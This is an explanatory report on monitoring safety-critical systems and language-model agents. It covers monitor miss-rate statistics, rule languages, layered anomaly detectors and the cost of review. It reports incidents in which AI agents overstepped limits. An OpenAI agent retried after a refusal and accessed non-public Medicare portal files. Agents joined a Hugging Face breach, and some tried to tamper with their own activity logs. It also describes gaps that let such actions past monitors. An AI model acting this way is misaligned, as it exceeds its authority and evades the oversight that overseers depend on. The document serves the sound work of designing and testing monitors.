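If a monitor misses 1% of dangers, its chance of passing 300 independent tests without a miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Passing all 300 therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a monitor that misses one danger in 150 would still have about a 13% chance of passing. In general, after n tests without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

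| Dangerous tests without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A single miss in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Each test of the monitor's miss rate has to contain the danger the monitor is meant to detect. If a certain danger arises once in 10,000 hours of driving, collecting 300 natural examples takes about 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would need 300 days. Even if the monitor caught all 300, its miss rate could still be 1%, which would let one danger through per million hours. To reach the aviation figure of one per billion hours, the miss rate would have to be 0.001%, which takes 300,000 dangerous tests without a miss. Only a simulator can supply that many, so the result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real driving.

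The tests must be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred images from ten drives may provide little more evidence than ten tests, because images from the same drive share the same light, road and camera. If engineers change the monitor or the system being monitored, the earlier test results may no longer apply.

Khan ran the detector on 600 recorded traces, just under half of the available set, from six agent frameworks and found no stale generation. The 95% interval for its frequency is 0 to 0.61%. Few of these traces contained the kind of shared memory that stale generation requires. The result shows that the problem was rare in those recordings, but it is not evidence that the detector would notice it elsewhere.

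### Statistical analysis of a taxiing aircraft

When only a few tests can be run, it makes sense to concentrate them where the system is most likely to fail. To do this, He and colleagues use SYSAI, a statistical tool that fits a model to the results of simulated runs and uses it to choose the next ones. It favours runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The findings supply rules and thresholds for R2U2, a monitor that checks temporal-logic rules while the system operates.

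The test system that He and colleagues used resembles the camera-guided taxiing aircraft that Gupta and colleagues studied. When He and colleagues varied the starting position and heading, almost none of the runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, and about half stayed within 40 feet. A looser limit would let every run pass, but the aircraft might then leave the runway. The limit therefore has to be based on the runway's width, and the analysis shows which starting positions allow the aircraft to stay within it.

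With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the picture.

He and colleagues also injected a fault by placing a black square in the camera image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. In many positions the square made no difference. It was risky near the horizon and most dangerous close to the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centreline. Reacting to every spot would cause many false alarms, so their monitor compares the spot's position with a map of the risky regions and ignores brief obstructions. If the risk remains high, the monitor can replace the network with a fallback, such as stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

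This is a good way to tie alarms to danger rather than to dirt alone. But the map is specific to one trained network, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining it. He and colleagues worked only in a simulator and report no detection or false-alarm rates, so their study shows how to design such a monitor but doesn't establish how well it works.

### Failures that the monitor and the system share

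The monitor in that study reads the network's own estimates and the brightness, contrast and obstruction of the same camera's images. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 2 m from the centreline when it is 15 m away, a check on that estimate passes. R2U2 can also accept independent data, and He and colleagues say a more realistic study would include GPS and runway maps.

Other shared parts cause similar problems:

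- **Training data.** If neither the network nor a learned monitor has seen the aircraft's afternoon shadow, both may misjudge the same image.
- **Clocks.** If a shared clock loses one second in every ten, a response that takes 5.5 s appears to take 4.95 s and meets a 5-second deadline.
- **Assumptions.** If engineers enter the wrong height for a water tank, a controller and a monitor derived from the same model will both let it overflow.

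These shared failures can greatly increase the share of errors that a monitor misses. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 journeys and its monitor misses 1% of errors. If the two fail independently, an error gets through once in 100,000 journeys. But suppose one error in ten comes from a camera fault that also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses all of these and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% of all errors. An error now gets through about once in 9,200 journeys, nearly 11 times as often.

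Testing the system and the monitor separately would not show how often the monitor misses the system's actual errors. Engineers have to measure that rate, as Dario and colleagues did with the residual hazard in their runway experiment.

A monitor from a different supplier, or one that uses a different algorithm, may still depend on the same camera or training images as the system it monitors, so these differences alone do not establish independence. Engineers can trace every input, clock, power supply, data set and assumption back to its source and list the ones that the monitor and the system share. They can then inject a fault into each shared part and check whether the monitor still raises an alarm in time. To test a shared assumption, they can run the system where the assumption is false, for example with a tank that is shorter than the one in the model.

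## Monitoring software agents that act through tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model receives an instruction, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it judges the task finished. It acts through tools, which are functions for jobs such as editing a file, querying a database or paying a bill. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that tools that directly edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

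### Instructions and authority

Most of a car's specified behaviour consists of limits that engineers wrote in advance, whereas most of an agent's consists of an instruction, such as "book me a flight to Rome on Friday", and a grant of authority to do certain things on the user's behalf. A program can rarely check directly whether the agent has followed the instruction or stayed within its authority. It can check technical permissions, but these usually allow more than the agent is authorised to do. For example, an agent with the password to a mailbox can delete every message in it, even if the user only wanted a reply to one.

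An agent's actions are also discrete. A car can be 1 m too close, but an email has either been sent or not, so there is little for a robustness value to measure. However, a monitor can hold back each action until it has finished checking, because most agents can wait, unlike a car moving at 20 m/s. Some agents cannot pause safely. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the data unusable.

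The harm an agent's action can cause depends on what it affects. The same delete command can remove a temporary file or the only copy of a company's accounts. To tell the two apart, a monitor needs to know what the file is and whether a backup exists, information that the command doesn't contain.

### Rules for single actions

The simplest monitor checks one action at a time, just before the agent carries it out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing such checks. Each rule has three parts:

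| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that starts the check | The agent is about to transfer money. |
| Check | Conditions that must all be true for the rule to act | The recipient is not a verified family member. |
| Enforce | The response | The user must confirm the transfer. |

In their example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule should allow this transfer but catch a payment to a new colleague also called Bob. If the programmer wrote the check to look up the name instead of the account number, it will find a Bob in the family and allow the payment to the colleague. The rule also ignores the amount, so it would interrupt a $5 payment to a plumber but allow a transfer of the user's entire savings to the son.

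Besides requiring confirmation, a rule can stop the agent, run a prepared action, or return the problem to the language model to choose a different action. The last option is the weakest safeguard because it relies on the model that made the mistake to correct it.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs programs. They gave it 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software. The agent often refused. Whenever a rule flagged a program, the researchers inspected the program and let it run if it could do no harm. The totals across all categories are:

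| Outcome | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to run a program | 422 |
| A rule flagged it and the researchers blocked it | 275 |
| A rule flagged it and the researchers let it run | 58 |
| No rule flagged it | 89 |

The rules therefore flagged 79% of the programs. Wang and colleagues report more than 90%, which is consistent with these results if two categories are left out. In those two, the agent ran 58 programs that did not contain the flaw it had been told to include, so there was nothing for the rules to find. Most of the other unflagged programs belonged to the category of side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets indirectly, for instance through the time a calculation takes. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in that category.

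About one in six alarms was a nuisance alarm, raised by a program the researchers judged harmless. The rate in ordinary use could be much higher or lower, because the test contained no ordinary programming tasks. The researchers had also written the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the result shows that the language can express such rules but is weaker evidence about risks nobody has described. They studied each flagged program carefully, whereas a user who gets ten confirmation requests an hour may approve them all without reading them.

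A second test, on an agent that controls a household robot, did include safe tasks. The rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule let the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of suitable ones, so it could water a houseplant but could not pour water on a laptop. The same rule would have stopped it from watering a plant missing from the list.

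AgentSpec also works with driving software. With rules from an earlier project, a simulated car obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. One of those rules changes the car's following and stopping distances when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 m, regardless of speed, so it has the same weakness as the 10 m rule.

Writing rules takes time, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write some. These rules flagged 87% of the risky programs. For the household robot, the paper gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which means that the rules missed about three in ten hazardous tasks. Elsewhere, it describes 95.56% as the share of risky tasks caught, which contradicts the recall figure. When asked to protect important configuration files, the model sometimes wrote rules that covered only the files named in its examples. It also banned all pouring when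 asked to prevent dangerous pouring.

Checking rules like these adds little delay. It took about 3 milliseconds per program, while the programming agent needed 25 seconds on average to complete a task. If a rule requires confirmation, the agent must also wait for the user to respond.

### When every step obeys the rules

If an agent may spend up to $50 at a time without approval, a rule that checks each purchase separately will allow sixty purchases of $49, for a total of $2,940. In this case, a monitor can easily catch the problem by keeping a running total, much as a stream-based monitor counts a drone's readings above its height limit.

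Other harmful sequences depend on order. An agent may have good reason to read customer records, and good reason to send emails outside the company, but reading a record and then emailing it to a stranger is a leak. In temporal logic, a rule against this could be

G(reads private data → G ¬ sends data outside)

This rule would prevent the leak, but it would also stop an agent from looking up a customer's invoice and emailing it to that customer. To allow the invoice, the monitor has to track which data went into the message and who may see them, even though a language model may have paraphrased the data.

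Designers can avoid some of these sequences altogether. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which the cloud database company Snowflake cites, treats an agent as riskiest when it combines untrusted input, private data, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside. If an agent that reads strangers' emails has no access to private data, a malicious email cannot make it leak any, but the agent can also do less.

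Sequences of actions are hardest to judge when their meaning depends on their purpose. A malicious user can split an attack into requests that each look innocent, or an agent can go beyond what a legitimate task requires. In an example from Snowflake, an agent resolving a support request retrieves restricted financial data and includes them in a reply to someone who is not entitled to see them. No fixed list of forbidden actions covers all such cases, so developers now use language models to judge the whole trace of a session. Khan's detector of concurrency anomalies also checks sequences, but only for four exactly defined patterns.

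A monitor that reads each agent's whole session separately can still miss an attack that involves many agents. In July 2026, roughly 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually. Arora also says current monitors tend to miss slow, persistent attempts, for the same reason a detector that adapts to recent data can miss a slow decline in a car's brakes.

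### Google's layered detector

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, is meant to analyse whole sessions without running a language model on all of them. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes how it handles an agent that answers questions about a shop's inventory using a tool that lists items. A user wants to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue.

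None of the calls causes an error or breaks an explicit policy. A statistical pass over all sessions flags this one for its unusually high number of repetitive calls. A language model then analyses the exchange and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue. The system reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, along with an explanation and recommended measures such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

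Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a further layer that examines individual tool calls and their parameters. Help Net Security says this layer is for cases that need a closer look.

The example shows that an unusual session may not be harmful. A competitor copying the catalogue and an employee doing the annual stocktake could produce the same calls. The verdict should depend on whether the user is allowed to see the whole catalogue, which a trace of tool calls may not show. Google Cloud's reference pages define the confidence score, 95% in this case, as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly, not the likelihood of harm, so a harmless stocktake could correctly receive a high score.

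The layers also limit each other, because the language model reads only what the statistical pass flags. Suppose the statistical pass flags 80% of harmful sessions and 2% of harmless ones, and the language model confirms 90% of the harmful sessions it reads and 5% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, the result would be:

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
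| Total | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by the statistical pass | 8 | 2,000 |
| Confirmed by the language model | 7 | 100 |

With these invented rates, the language model reads about 2,000 sessions instead of 100,000, and false alarms drop from 2,000 to 100. But two harmful sessions never reach the model, so improving it would not help detect them. A statistical pass is likely to miss an agent that opens one confidential file once in an otherwise ordinary session. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

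The detector may also flag an action only after it has happened. Google Cloud says it analyses the logs in "near real-time", separately from the agent's work, so that it does not slow the agent down, although PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* describes it as working in real time. A developer can program the agent to check for findings and block its next tool call. This would interrupt the copying of a long catalogue but would not recall a payment, so payments need a check beforehand, like AgentSpec's.

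The detector can analyse only agents whose logs meet its requirements, including a record of every prompt and response. Other agents never appear in the list of agents it can monitor, so an operator who sees no findings for an agent has to check that it was on the list.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake has published a rare count of what alarms from an agent monitor turn out to be. Its detector reconstructs the order of requests, decisions and actions in a session, and looks mainly for users who misuse agents for cyberattacks. The company ran it on recordings of its own staff's sessions. For 610 flagged sessions, reviewers examined the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

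| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

About one alarm in 29 was a confirmed detection. If all the candidates and unresolved cases were also real, the share would be 8%. The base-rate calculation predicts a low share for rare events, even with a good detector.

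These internal vendor figures measure precision, the share of alarms that are real. They do not measure how much misuse the detector missed, because the reviewers looked only at sessions it had flagged. The detector would have found 81% of cases (21 of 26) if it missed 5, but only 4% if it missed 500, and the count of 610 is consistent with both. Snowflake warns against reading the figures as accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

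Most of the flagged work was legitimate but involved the same steps as an attack. Engineers were testing defences, checking permissions and troubleshooting systems. Snowflake concludes that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context, which is a reason for caution about scores like the 95% in Google's example. The confirmed cases ranged in seriousness from attempts that other controls had blocked to actions that took effect.

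In a further account, Snowflake describes a two-stage version of the detector. A cheap model screens every session, and a more capable one reassesses the flagged sessions with added information, such as the user's role and what the user has permission to do. The company tried it on two groups:

- **Authorised attackers.** In about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to attack Snowflake's own systems, the detector found risky activity by every user, but raised no alarms once it took their authorisation into account.
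- **Ordinary engineers.** In about 12,000 sessions, it flagged three people. In one case an agent had gone beyond its task and terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing development work that resembled a scan of the network.

This suggests that context removes many nuisance alarms, but the result for the authorised attackers is good only if none of them exceeded their authority. A monitor that relies on recorded permissions will also rely on them when they are out of date or too generous.

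Three other language models read every trace in the evaluation, including those the detector had cleared, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for missed detections, but models with similar training could all overlook the same anomaly. Snowflake does not publish a miss rate.

If the screening model crashes or returns an unreadable answer, Snowflake's detector records a failure and tries again rather than recording the session as harmless.

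### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had been researching public spending on medicine, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government later released emails and text messages about the incident, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of this timeline:

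| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after searching through past runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check of its inbox. |
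| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability. |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public. |

OpenAI therefore detected the access itself, but did so up to 54 days late, by searching old records. The government learned of it 84 days after the event, when Services Australia found OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it.

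The government portal restricted access to its files, but the published accounts mention no instructions to the agent beyond the research task. A task like that defines a topic but does not specify which sources the agent may use or what it should do when a website refuses a request. OpenAI said afterwards that its models "took actions we did not intend", but a monitor can check actions against an intention only if someone has turned it into a rule. Arora argues that, for agents in general, a monitor can be only as good as the boundary it checks against.

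He suggests one rule that would have helped. When an agent meets a refusal and then tries another way, the monitor should treat this as a warning sign. A stricter version would forbid any further attempt until a person approves one:

G(refused → ((¬ attempt U approved) ∨ G ¬ attempt))

The part after "or" (∨) is necessary because an agent that simply gives up has also behaved correctly, even if no approval ever comes.

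"Attempt" is hard to define. Information Age reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. A rule about repeated attempts on the same website would not have connected the two. A broader rule, covering any attempt after any refusal, would have connected them, but it would also stop an agent that finds a dead link and looks for the report elsewhere. Many of the harmless sessions in Snowflake's review involved permission checks and troubleshooting, where refusals are routine.

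A list of approved sources would be easier to check, but it would also have prevented the agent from finding useful public data on sites that nobody had thought to include. That loss matters for a research task, though it may be acceptable for an agent that, according to Information Age, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The extent of the harm is less clear. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Albanese said there was no evidence so far of a broader compromise of the network. The access was unauthorised regardless of its consequences, and a monitor that raised alerts only on signs of harm might have missed it.

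### The cost of logging and review

OpenAI could find the Medicare incident in August only because it had kept records from June. But complete records are expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories. They consider it impractical to keep a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and other companies hold some of the data.

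They point out that network engineers faced a similar problem and solved it partly by sampling, such as recording one data packet in every 1,000. Sampling works for problems that involve a lot of traffic. A one-in-1,000 sample has a 63% chance of including at least one instance of a harmful action that an agent repeats 1,000 times, but only a 0.1% chance of including a single harmful payment. Their main proposal, which suits agents better, is that an operator should log and check an agent in proportion to the harm it could do. An agent that assesses loans would then get far more attention than one that summarises meetings.

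Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found that classifiers which check its models' output for policy violations increased the cost of running the models by 23%. It reduced the increase to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flags. As with Google's and Snowflake's similar arrangements, violations that the light check misses never reach the thorough one.

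People still have to review the alarms. Snowflake's detector processes about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or up to 36. If each review took half an hour, 36 would take 18 hours, which is more than two people could do in a working day. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, 71% of staff in security teams that handle thousands of alerts daily report burnout, and these teams routinely miss important signals.

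Searching an agent's old records can cost more than checking them as they are created. *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity by its agents and is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. The Indian Express puts the cost of the review at more than $500,000 a day, or over $15 million for a month.

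Developers can also restrict agents, for example by running them in a sandbox, a closed environment with few connections to anything else. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions cannot replace monitoring because they work only against failures that someone has predicted. Snowflake uses both. Restrictions also reduce the monitoring needed, because an agent without access to payments needs no monitor for payments.

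### Developers' accounts of their own agents

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a long-running model that failed during limited use inside the company in ways that tests before its release to staff had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. The account dates from 20 July, a month after the access to the Medicare portal. It supports monitoring during use, since the earlier tests missed these failures, but it is OpenAI's description of its own remedy and not an independent test.

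Other developers report similar difficulties. In June, Google DeepMind published a plan for monitoring the agents that write code and act on its internal systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote the company's expectation that containing and overseeing these agents will become increasingly costly. They also mention that an agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data in March 2026, and nobody caught it for two hours.

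METR, an AI safety research organisation, has described a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The monitor is a separate AI system that pauses the agent and alerts a person if the proposed action seems harmful. The Indian Express reports that METR identified four ways for a harmful action to get through: the monitor's criteria may not cover it, it may never reach the monitor, the monitor may fail to flag it, or a reviewer may approve it by mistake. If the safeguard against each of these failures worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the four together would stop only about 81% of harmful actions.

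The logs can also be unreliable. According to Arora, the investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that about one in five of the agents involved had tried to tamper with records of their own activity. A comparable fault in a car would be a controller that could rewrite radar readings before the monitor received them. Operators can reduce this risk by having the tools, not the agent, write the log and by storing it where the agent has no permission to change it.
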